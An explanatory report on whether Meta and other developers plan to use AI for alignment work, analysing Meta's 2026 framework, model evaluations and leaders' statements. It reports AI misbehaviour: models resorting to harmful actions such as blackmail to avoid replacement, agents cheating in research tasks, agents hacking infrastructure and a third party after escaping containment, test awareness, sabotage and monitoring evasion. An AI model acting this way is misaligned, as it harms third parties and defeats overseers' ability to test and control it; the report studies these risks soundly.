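# AI-assisted alignment in the safety documents of Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers

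## What would count as giving AI a role in solving alignment?

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the central difficulty as generalisation, since a model can behave well in every situation its training covered and still act differently in a new one. Some developers now expect AI systems to help with alignment by grading other models' behaviour, helping people check work that has become too hard to check alone, or doing the research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written about this at length. It is harder to tell whether Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the main Chinese developers expect the same, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as giving AI a role.

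### The terms

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. Their example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. They use "know" loosely, to include a bias the model picked up in training. They distinguish misalignment from ordinary mistakes, such as when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. That agent does harm, but it doesn't knowingly go against anyone's intent. Better information would have prevented its mistake, but wouldn't help with the misaligned system's false answers and might make them more convincing.

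Much of the evidence on what developers intend comes from frontier safety frameworks, which date only from September 2023. In these documents, developers publish how they will identify, test for and reduce catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Companies first wrote them voluntarily, and some laws now require them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must test more or add safeguards. Microsoft, for instance, rates a model's usefulness for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as low, medium, high or critical. A model is rated high if, for example, it gives meaningful help to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with a science degree, in developing and delivering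 a known weapon. The rating guides Microsoft's decisions about safeguards and release.

Two of the dangers in these frameworks bear directly on alignment. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system getting a criminal's help to smuggle out its own weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, which would be a step towards loss of control. In a real but milder incident, OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with heavy restrictions. This was not a loss of control, because people could still shut systems down.

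Automated AI R&D is AI doing the research and engineering that improves AI. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, while before June the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. Amazon and Microsoft both list automated AI R&D as a danger in their frameworks. A developer that lists it has said that AI may come to do AI research and that this could be hazardous, but not that it intends to use the same ability for alignment.

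### Three roles for AI

AI-assisted alignment means any use of AI systems to help align AI systems. This ranges from a routine grading script to an AI system that replaces the alignment team, so this section discusses the three roles below separately.

In the training-and-testing role, AI grades or attacks a present-day model, or filters or produces its training data. This is now ordinary practice at the leading laboratories. Pachocki describes a core method of alignment training in which developers reward a model for following a written specification, usually as judged by another AI (AI feedback). Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment effort in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, describes an automated audit in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). One model receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to draw the model under test into misbehaving. A separate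 model then judges the transcript. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available measure of alignment.

In the oversight role (scalable oversight), AI helps people judge model output that they cannot reliably judge alone. Google DeepMind calls this amplified oversight. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that most of DeepMind's effort in this area goes into debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the flaw in a wrong answer. They also report that people checking the facts in AI output did much better with evidence that an AI had gathered for them. But also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, and their accuracy fell.

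In the research role (automated alignment research), AI proposes, runs and interprets experiments on how to align AI. A detailed example comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which they produced in Anthropic's fellows programme in 2026. They gave agents built on Claude, Anthropic's model, ten known failures to fix in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (caving in to what a user believes). Four agents surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel. Each chose a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single processor, and passed it to a separate evaluator. On each benchmark the evaluator computed the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

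(score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. That mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one.

Anthropic reported that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the ideas of six experienced human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans had up to eight hours and no chance to revise. Claude's best method beat the best human idea by only 20%. Still, the methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is decent evidence that AI can do this kind of research where success is measurable. Success can't be measured this way for most of the hard problems in alignment,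 and Chen and colleagues picked measurable failures partly because an automated researcher is riskier where its errors can slip past a human judge.

### Where the boundaries fall

A classifier that blocks questions about weapons reads what a user types, estimates the chance of harm, and stops the exchange if the estimate is high. This is AI doing safety work, but it guards against the user and doesn't change how well aligned the underlying model is. Shah and colleagues treat such filters as a defence against misuse, which seems right. If the developer also uses the classifier's scores in training to reward the model for declining, AI shapes the model's own behaviour, which is the training-and-testing role. In all twelve frameworks METR compared, developers promise some safeguards on deployed models, so counting every filter would credit nearly every developer with AI-assisted alignment.

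A model that critiques code too long for a person to review counts as oversight if the purpose is to check whether another AI did what people asked. A bug-finder that a company sells to its customers is just a product. An engineer can review forty lines of code unaided, so a critic only saves time. With forty thousand lines, the engineer has to rely on the critic's verdict, and somebody has to explain why the critic should be trusted. Anthropic faced this problem in the experiment above, where it had a Claude model read about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents at work. The model found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because this generation of models tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it adds that future models might not.

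An agent that designs and runs an alignment experiment has a research role. Cases that fall just short of this are harder to classify. According to Leike, Claude was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the transcript reading by January 2026. But if people still choose the question, design the experiment and interpret the result, the AI is an assistant, however much it helps. An alignment team's use of a coding tool therefore does not count as automated alignment research. An agent that designs experiments to make models faster or cheaper does not count either, because it automates AI R&D that is not about alignment.

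### From a mention to a plan

A developer can mention any of these roles without meaning much by it. A plan needs a named problem, a named role for AI, resources, a date or trigger, and a way to check the AI's work. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the best-known pledge of this kind, had all five. Its subject was superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work.

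| Part of the test | What would satisfy it | OpenAI's pledge of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A specific difficulty, beyond "safety" in general | Making AI much smarter than humans follow human intent |
| Role for AI | A stated job in training and testing, oversight or research | A "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" |
| Resources | People, money or computing power set aside | A new team and 20% of the computing power secured to date |
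| Date or trigger | A deadline, or a capability threshold that sets the work going | Four years |
| Check | A method for catching bad or dishonest work by the AI | Automated searches for bad behaviour, and deliberately misaligned models to see whether the tests catch them |

The check on the AI is the most important part to include, because an AI that helps with alignment may itself be misaligned. A plan that doesn't address this possibility assumes the alignment it is meant to achieve.

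The five-part test covers only what a developer has published, so a company can pass and then fail to deliver. Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave the team the promised computing power. The test also doesn't assess whether a plan would work, so it is easier to pass than the standard that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, applies to company strategies. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asks for detailed agendas that are "highly likely to solve" the core problems of alignment and control. By that standard, it found no explicit strategy even at Anthropic or OpenAI.

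### What the leading laboratories say in 2026

OpenAI still gives AI a central role in alignment research. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that to make enough progress on alignment "we will need AIs to iterate alongside us". The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says this system could also do alignment research, but admits it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. It no longer specifies a share of computing power for alignment. Pachocki says that reading models' written reasoning, OpenAI's main check on them, is becoming less reliable.

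At Anthropic, Leike describes the aim as a model that is as good as people at alignment research and can be trusted to do it. The company has run experiments toward this but has published no deadline. Its public roadmap, updated in October (Anthropic, 2026), has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none for automated alignment research. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the one alignment goal the roadmap used to have, with a target date of 1 October 2026 and a stated level of confidence for each part. Google DeepMind relies on oversight. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI may take on more safety tasks, but that their approach was "not primarily targeted" at building an AI that does safety research. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, report that the approach has hardly changed in outline. So none of the three has a current public plan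 as complete on paper as OpenAI's was in 2023. It would be unfair to hold other developers to a standard that the leaders miss, so it is more useful to compare plans part by part.

### The companies and the documents

This report covers Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It draws on their safety frameworks, the reports they publish with new models, their research papers and their leaders' public statements, up to 5 December 2026. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no individual frameworks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba's cloud division, which had instead signed a shared set of Chinese commitments. The evidence on these three therefore comes mostly from papers and model reports. Some comparisons also describe frameworks that have since been replaced. METR's, from December 2025, describes a Meta framework that covered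 only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta replaced that framework in April 2026.

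## What do Meta's safety documents say about AI and alignment?

Meta's first framework, the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), did not cover alignment. Published in February 2025, it covered two kinds of catastrophe, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and in both the danger was that a person would use a model to do harm. An outcome qualified only if it was catastrophic, was immediate or irremediable, and could not be achieved with existing tools. Meta also had to be able to trace and simulate a plausible path to it. The company said that working back from such outcomes would keep it from spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks".

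The replacement, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of 7 April 2026, keeps those criteria and adds loss of control as a third domain. Meta defines the term narrowly, requiring that people have no feasible way of regaining control and that the AI systems be able to affect the world on a large scale. Since the criteria stayed the same, Meta apparently now thinks it can describe and measure at least some routes to losing control. It still calls its threat modelling in this domain "nascent", and it has included only the routes it understands best.

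### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

Meta also changed its policy for models found to be dangerous. In 2025, the label for a model at the critical level was "Stop development", and the label for the next level down, high, was "Do not release". The change log of the 2026 framework gives the new labels as "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations".

This is partly a retreat, but the rules changed less than the labels did. The 2025 stop applied only to risks that Meta couldn't mitigate, and it ended once Meta found adequate mitigations. Under the 2026 rules, Meta may continue developing a critical model only if it has finished its risk assessments and shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta dropped its explicit promise to pause while it investigates. The newer text implies a pause, but Meta's own officials decide when risks are "within acceptable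 levels".

Meta also lowered the threshold for the critical level. In 2025 a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which Meta now defines as being an essential controlling factor in it. In 2026 a model reaches the critical level if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, meaning that the model would be a material factor. The reference to continued development matters for automated AI R&D because a model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, before it is released to customers.

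### Why Meta treats automated AI R&D as a threat

Meta thinks many of the harms that could follow a loss of control are impossible to foresee, so it doesn't try to list them. It looks for safeguards that would have to fail in many of the scenarios that lead to disaster. The framework names two, the ability to understand a model before deployment and the ability to oversee it in operation.

In Meta's scenario for automated AI R&D, development accelerates until new capabilities and behaviours emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. Suppose Meta needs six weeks to test a model, and its engineers produce a significantly better one every six months. If AI agents cut the six months to four weeks, the next model would be ready before Meta had finished testing the last one, and Meta would have to hold models back or test them less. This could happen without any misalignment, even if the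 research agents did exactly what the engineers asked. Meta's other scenarios do involve misalignment, with a model behaving differently in testing than in use or getting round the systems that monitor it.

If AI can speed up building models, it can probably speed up testing them too, which is a large part of the case for AI-assisted alignment. Meta raises this possibility in a footnote to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026, noting that faster AI progress could equally bring rapid advances in evaluation and defence. Meta's safety documents come no closer to the idea than this. Meta attaches no project to the observation, and evaluation and defence are only part of alignment.

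### The two-stage test

Meta decides in two stages whether a model poses this threat. The first is a capability checkpoint, which tests whether the model can consistently complete, on its own, software engineering tasks that would take a professional familiar with such work two or more hours. Meta rates a model that fails this and the other loss-of-control checkpoints "moderate or lower" and requires no specific mitigations for it.

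A model that passes goes on to a harder evaluation of whether it can autonomously complete research tasks representative of the work of a senior research engineer improving AI at Meta, or whether it substantially accelerates AI progress from historical rates. Either can be enough. To show this acceleration, according to a footnote, the model would have to saturate benchmarks within six months of their release in several domains, such as mathematical reasoning, scientific knowledge, multimodal reasoning (which includes images) and tasks for AI agents. A model saturates a benchmark when it scores so high that the benchmark no longer measures improvement. In each domain, the model would have to do this on at least two of the latest benchmarks released within an 18-month period.

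A hypothetical model reliably fixes software faults that take an experienced engineer three hours. It passes the checkpoint, so Meta tries it on research tasks. It runs experiments well but needs a person to decide which ones are worth running, so it falls short of a senior research engineer. Meta then finds that the model has saturated two mathematics benchmarks released four and five months ago and two new benchmarks for agents. It still does poorly on recent tests of scientific knowledge and multimodal reasoning.

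Whether this counts as acceleration depends on how many domains Meta requires. The footnote refers to "multiple" domains and lists four only as examples. If two are enough, Meta would do more threat modelling and write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, to decide whether the risk is high or critical. If Meta requires all four, the model's risk stays at moderate or lower, and Meta can release it without special precautions against loss of control.

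A more serious weakness is that the benchmark criterion can show that AI is improving quickly but not why, so a model could meet it without having sped up any research. A model that had begun to speed up Meta's research might also take months to affect benchmark scores, and the danger is that testing falls behind in the meantime.

Meta also considers how a model tends to behave. For example, a model past the checkpoint should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. It should also take harmful actions in at most 50% of cases on Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether an AI agent will do harm to pursue its goal or avoid replacement. Meta says it may revise these figures. The figures are lenient, since an agent that resorted to blackmail or espionage in nearly half of cases would meet the second threshold.

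### What Meta found in its own models

In April 2026, Meta unveiled Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit it had set up the year before (Kahn, 2026). Meta rated Muse Spark's loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower". It compared the model's research abilities with indicative thresholds, which inform the rating but don't determine it.

Muse Spark solved 42.9% of a set of software tasks that take a professional more than an hour, against a threshold of about 50%. These tasks were easier than the two-hour tasks in the framework, so the shortfall is, if anything, stronger evidence that the model was below the checkpoint. Muse Spark reached medal standard in 15.8% of attempts at machine-learning competitions, against a threshold of 60%, and submitted its work after an average of about four of the 24 hours allowed. On 20 research tasks drawn from published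 papers, it beat the best human result on five, though not reliably. Meta and an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, also tested whether Muse Spark could evade monitoring, and Meta concluded that it could not yet do so reliably.

Apollo found that Muse Spark showed awareness of being tested at the highest rate it had ever observed, and said this made it hard to tell genuine alignment from good behaviour put on for the evaluation. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or informed the decision to launch. On the Agentic Misalignment evaluation, Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, just within the framework's example limit, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta pointed out that Muse Spark did not yet work as an agent in its products.

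Apollo also reported that Muse Spark could complete several short sabotage tasks in a simulated AI research setting when told to. Meta treats this result as preliminary and did not base its rating on it. Before using such a model for alignment research, a developer would have to rule out sabotage, which would require this sort of test.

By July the next model had solved 24 of 42 software tasks at least once, which was enough to trigger further tests, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Muse Spark 1.1 then beat expert results on seven of the 20 research tasks, again inconsistently, and trailed models from Anthropic or OpenAI on newer coding benchmarks. Meta kept the rating at "moderate or lower". These benchmarks are only proxies for the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, but a model that is erratic on well-defined tasks probably couldn't do the real job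 unaided either.

The new model's rate of harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment fell to 1.1%. Most of the improvement looks real, because the rate was still only 4.1% in the 25% of runs where the model voiced no suspicion that it was being tested. Meta also tested a related model for loss of control, as described in a shorter document, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*.

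Within four weeks of the July report, Meta had to disclose an incident. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) writes in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests and autonomously hacked a third party. The incident doesn't strictly contradict the loss-of-control rating, which covers evaluation and monitoring. Meta's framework places losing the ability to contain AI in a separate group of "emerging" risks, which need more research before the company can rate them. After August that looks like a gap, because a model had got past Meta's containment while officially rated at the lowest level of loss-of-control risk.

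### What Meta intends to do about it

For the near term, Meta sets out four mitigations for loss of control:

- expanding the systems that detect the relevant behaviour, both before and during deployment
- developing safety cases before models show the abilities that the harder evaluation looks for
- researching and applying ways to keep models monitorable as they become more capable
- setting up ways to track how autonomous research affects the rate of AI progress.

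The framework's section on future work adds three areas of research: better and more reliable evaluations, more robust mitigation techniques, and more advanced monitoring of models after deployment. AI could plausibly help with all seven, but Meta does not assign alignment research to AI in any of them. In the last mitigation, which is the most relevant, Meta proposes to measure autonomous research but does not mention using it for safety.

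Set against the five parts of a plan, the framework does best on the problem and worst on the role for AI.

| Part of the test | What Meta's 2026 framework offers |
|---|---|
| Problem | Specific: losing the ability to evaluate models before deployment or monitor them in operation |
| Role for AI | Monitoring systems, but no role in alignment research |
| Resources | "Sufficient" people, money and computing power for risk work, with no amount |
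| Date or trigger | Capability checkpoints, which trigger more testing and possibly safeguards |
| Check | Tests for deception and for evading oversight, but no method for checking alignment work by AI |

The framework's triggers have had an effect in practice. When Muse Spark 1.1 passed a checkpoint, Meta ran more tests. But the triggers only lead to evaluation and mitigation. Nothing in the framework would lead Meta to use a future model for alignment work, even if that model passed every stage.

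Meta also gives a reason to be wary of using AI for oversight. One of the emerging risks it lists is that people may no longer be able to effectively understand, review or override AI decisions. This can happen when AI output outgrows what people can supervise, including because they have relied on AI for supervision for so long that their own skills have declined. Meta adds that the erosion can be gradual, and that people may find they cannot step in when a system malfunctions.

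An engineer who has read only AI summaries of test results for three years may no longer notice when a summary leaves out an important failure. The objection holds even if the AI supervisor is perfectly aligned, because people would still lose the ability to take over from it. People may be unable to supervise advanced models without help, so the objection doesn't show that AI oversight is a mistake, but a developer using it should keep some people in practice at judging the work themselves. Meta relies on automated monitoring and expects to need new monitoring systems to assess this risk, but it doesn't require this practice.

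### The Director and the model spec

The 2026 framework names a Director of Alignment and Risk, whose duties are those of a risk manager rather than a head of alignment research. The Director assesses and mitigates risks, prepares the reports on new models, updates the framework, and reports on risks from the company's internal use of AI. The Director and the Chief AI Officer together assign the risk level each model has before safeguards are applied. The Chief AI Officer (Alexandr Wang, according to Kahn) supervises the Director and must ensure that the Director has the resources listed in the table.

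Meta also promised to publish a model spec, a description of how it intends each of its most capable models to behave. The spec would cover honesty, following instructions, accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion, and Meta would test each model against it and publish the results. Outsiders could then see what Meta means by an aligned model. As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have published the spec as a separate document.

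The nearest substitute is a list of behavioural principles in the July report. Under the first, the model must remain open to Meta's oversight and correction and must not undermine training, evaluation or control. Others cover honesty, not contributing to unaccountable concentrations of power, and taking instructions only from the parties the model serves.

### Training a model on the reasons for rules

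*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) gives Meta's most developed account of how it shapes a model's behaviour. Earlier models learned to handle particular situations one at a time, for instance by refusing a request or pointing to a trusted source. This worked but was hard to extend to every case. For Muse Spark, Meta turned its safety guidelines into testable principles and trained the model on the reasons behind them, hoping it would cope better with situations nobody had anticipated.

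A model that has learned to refuse one particular request for someone's home address may not extend that refusal to a request to work out the address from the background of a holiday photo. It is more likely to refuse the second request if it has learned why the first is dangerous.

Meta stresses that people remain in charge. Its teams design the principles, check them against realistic scenarios and add safeguards for what the model misses. So this is a method for aligning a model that can reason, and Meta doesn't give any AI system the job of working out what the principles should be or how to instil them. The post's one prediction is that the protections will improve as the model's reasoning improves. If that is right, part of alignment would get easier as AI advances. But the guidelines mostly concern content, conversation and the handling of different viewpoints, and success there might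 not carry over to a model that could undermine its own tests.

Meta does use AI to test the result. For the July report, it ran an automated audit much like the one Leike describes at Anthropic, in which the auditor can back up and try another approach when one fails. The auditors included a version of Muse Spark and models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta also used a version of its own model to help write attacks on earlier versions. In exploratory interviews, it asked Muse Spark for feedback on the model's training and deployment. The audits and attacks belong to the training-and-testing role. The interviews are harder to classify, but they fall well short of having the model do research.

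One set of Meta's audits provides some evidence on whether teaching a model reasons is enough. Meta wrote roughly 1,400 scenarios in which its principles conflict or their limits are unclear, and had AI auditors put Muse Spark 1.1 under sustained pressure. In the 237 cases where two principles conflicted but one answer was clearly right, the model failed in 21. In most of these failures, it identified the right answer early, defended it repeatedly and gave in late in the conversation, typically after accepting a false or unverified claim of authorisation. Meta concludes that the model understood the conflict but failed to withstand the pressure. The auditors were trying hard to produce failures, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But better reasoning would not obviously help a model that already knows the right answer when it gives in.

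## What have Meta's leaders and researchers said about alignment risk?

Meta's safety documents describe no role for AI in alignment research, possibly because the company's leaders never thought alignment needed a special research effort. Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, publicly argued for roughly that view for years as Meta's chief AI scientist. Fortune (2026) reports that he left in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). The people who now run Meta's AI work have said rather different things.

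### LeCun on the limits of language models

LeCun's case against alarm starts from the claim that large language models won't reach human-level intelligence. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which he said "just scaling up" these models would not get there. At Davos in January 2026, he argued that the models had succeeded because "language is easy". They can pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but they don't deal with the physical world, which is why there are still no domestic robots. Brown University (2026) reported on 1 April that he had called the industry's bet on them "complete BS". French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at VivaTech 2026 he granted that they were superhuman at translation and some coding, but still saw no path to human-level intelligence through them.

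In an undated talk that Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises, he estimated that human-level AI was five to ten years away and would probably come from a different architecture, one that learns how the world works from video and other sensory data. He also said that language models use the same amount of computation on every response, however hard the question, and cannot think at length.

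That last criticism is weaker now, because current models reason at length before they answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

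Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and concludes that human-level AI has not arrived. LeCun could add that Claude still can't do physical chores such as loading a dishwasher. Even if both points are right, they don't make alignment less urgent, because a language model can do serious harm without human-level intelligence or a body. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun's claim about human-level intelligence is still unresolved, but it doesn't justify relaxing about today's models.

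### LeCun on domination and guardrails

LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people seek power because they evolved as social animals competing for survival. They argued that a machine has no such history, so it would seek power only if somebody built that drive into it.

In a public exchange with LeCun that autumn, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If the reward is 1 and there is a 5% chance that someone switches the robot off on the way, its expected reward is 0.95. If it can first disable that person without losing any reward, its expected reward rises to 1. A robot that simply maximises reward will therefore disable the person, even though it has no survival instinct and no wish to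 rule anyone. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of the argument in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. They expect a superintelligent system to pursue goals, and probably the wrong ones.

Language models are not simple reward maximisers, so the coffee example doesn't settle how they will behave. Meta's results on the Agentic Misalignment test are more informative. Muse Spark did badly, although presumably nobody at Meta had tried to make it seek power. The next version did much better, which gives LeCun some support because it suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour by fairly ordinary means.

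LeCun's answer to Russell was that a sensible designer would add safeguards to the objective. He has since proposed an architecture that works this way. The system uses a model of the world to predict the outcome of each possible plan, scores the outcomes, and acts on the best plan that breaks no rule:

minimise task cost(predicted outcome), subject to every guardrail(predicted outcome) being satisfied

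A kitchen robot might look for the quickest route to carry a pan of boiling water to the sink, with a guardrail that keeps the pan at least a metre from any person. If a child stood in the way, the robot would reject that route. LeCun compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation have made very safe.

The guardrail applies only to the predicted outcome, so if the robot's world model misses the child behind the door, the dangerous route passes the check. A better planner also searches more plans, so it is more likely to find one that satisfies the written rule while defeating its purpose. Someone still has to write rules that hold up against that search, which is much of what alignment researchers mean by the alignment problem. Aircraft engineers could also learn from crashes, whereas Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligence with the wrong goals would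 be lethal.

Even if the design works, it does little to make the models companies sell today safer. Language Log also quotes LeCun calling for systems that are controllable and safe "by design", unlike language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. By that standard, Meta's Muse models are not safe by design.

LeCun has not softened his position since leaving Meta. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview published on 1 October 2026, he called the year's incidents with rogue agents "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done what people asked and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had just named poor understanding of cybersecurity as a main reason AI might do great harm. LeCun and the researcher largely agree about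 what went wrong but disagree about how worrying it is. LeCun is probably right that better containment would have stopped these particular incidents. But it is still an alignment failure when an agent breaks into another company while doing exactly what it was told, because its developers did not intend that.

### Why a sceptic would not plan for AI-assisted alignment

Someone who thinks alignment is ordinary engineering has no reason to plan a special effort to have AI do alignment research. An aircraft manufacturer tests its wings with simulation software without publishing a four-year programme to build an automated safety researcher. A sceptic at an AI company could likewise let models grade training data or even run experiments because it saves time, and see no reason to announce it.

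OpenAI's 2023 pledge depended on the opposite belief, that people would be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The two views differ on whether supervision gets harder as AI becomes more capable. If guardrails hold however capable the system is, people can go on checking AI much as they check other machines. If not, they will need help from AI and will need to know in advance whether they can trust it. LeCun's scepticism would explain why Meta has no plan for AI-assisted alignment, if his former colleagues shared it.

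### Zuckerberg's view of alignment

Mark Zuckerberg's position has changed more than LeCun's. In a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, would be safer than closed ones because many outsiders could examine them. He also expected that if AI was widely deployed, large institutions could use it to keep smaller bad actors in check. Outside scrutiny helps to find faults, but only those that people can recognise, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

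A year later, Zuckerberg was more guarded. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, he wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", slowly but undeniably. He expected superintelligence to raise new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, reported this as a shift. The letter doesn't mention alignment or how Meta would deal with AI that improves itself.

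In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg describes the conventional view of alignment as hoping to perfect a single benevolent superintelligence, and calls it "fundamentally flawed". He argues that no one system can be benevolent to everybody because people want different things. He would give each person an agent that shares their goals, within legal and safety limits, and rely on the agents and their owners to check one another.

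This is a reasonable objection to letting one company choose everyone's values. But alignment is also about whether a system reliably pursues *anyone's* intentions, and giving agents to more people doesn't make the agents reliable. If millions of agents share a hidden fault, they may all fail together. Zuckerberg suggests, however, that rival laboratories with different models would add another check.

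He admits that personal agents need to be aligned before billions of people will adopt them. He also argues that if billions are using and scrutinising such agents, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This second inference is weaker, because popularity is evidence only about the behaviour users can see. People can judge whether an agent booked the right flight, but they are much worse at noticing that it flatters them or that it would behave differently with more power.

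Zuckerberg sees a dilemma in self-improvement. He thinks any laboratory that doesn't let AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself will fall behind, but a system that does improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. He proposes that Meta and its allies put enough computing power into self-improvement to stay competitive, and give the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals.

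Zuckerberg wants a majority of intelligence to stay under human direction, but a commitment about hardware doesn't ensure that. At his own figure of 100 times the efficiency of everything else, a self-improving system would match the rest of the world combined with just under 1% of the computing power. With 10%, it would have about 11 times the effective capacity of everyone else. A majority of the hardware would keep people ahead only if the efficiency gains spread quickly to the systems they use.

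Two further claims in the essay count against automated alignment research. Zuckerberg writes that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition" advancing its own goals. This doesn't follow, because an AI can do AI research that people assign to it, as Anthropic's agents did when they worked on a set of known alignment failures. He also thinks the most dangerous path is for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A company that held back its best model to work on alignment would be taking something close to that path, so Zuckerberg has a principled reason to distrust such a plan even if he doesn't doubt the risk.

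The essay makes firmer commitments about governance. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta was returning to open releases with a new model, Muse Glimmer, and planned to release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2.

### The calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies and countries coordinate to slow AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounded fairly sympathetic. 格隆汇's *Meta首席AI官：AI能力加速发展，行业需审慎前行* (2026), a Chinese financial news item of 13 September, reports him as saying that alignment is central to AI that benefits everyone. He said that alignment had to progress quickly to keep up with fast-growing capabilities, and that the whole industry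 should act with care.

Two days later Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that people won't want agents that are misaligned with them, so laboratories have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports that Zuckerberg gave the example of Meta delaying its Muse agent over safety and security without asking anyone else to do the same. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that the delay was several months and that he also cited the "significant liability" companies face. Later that month he repeated his opposition but accepted that a company could pause over safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

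The delay is evidence that a company can restrain itself. But customers can punish only the failures that reach them. Muse Spark 1.1 hacked a third party during a cybersecurity test that summer, and the victim may not have been a customer. The incentive for caution is weakest for models that a company uses internally, which are also the ones that would speed up AI research. Competition also works against caution. Zuckerberg had argued in August that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". In October, Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, called him an accelerationist and thought Meta's arrival at the frontier had ended any hope of pacing frontier AI development.

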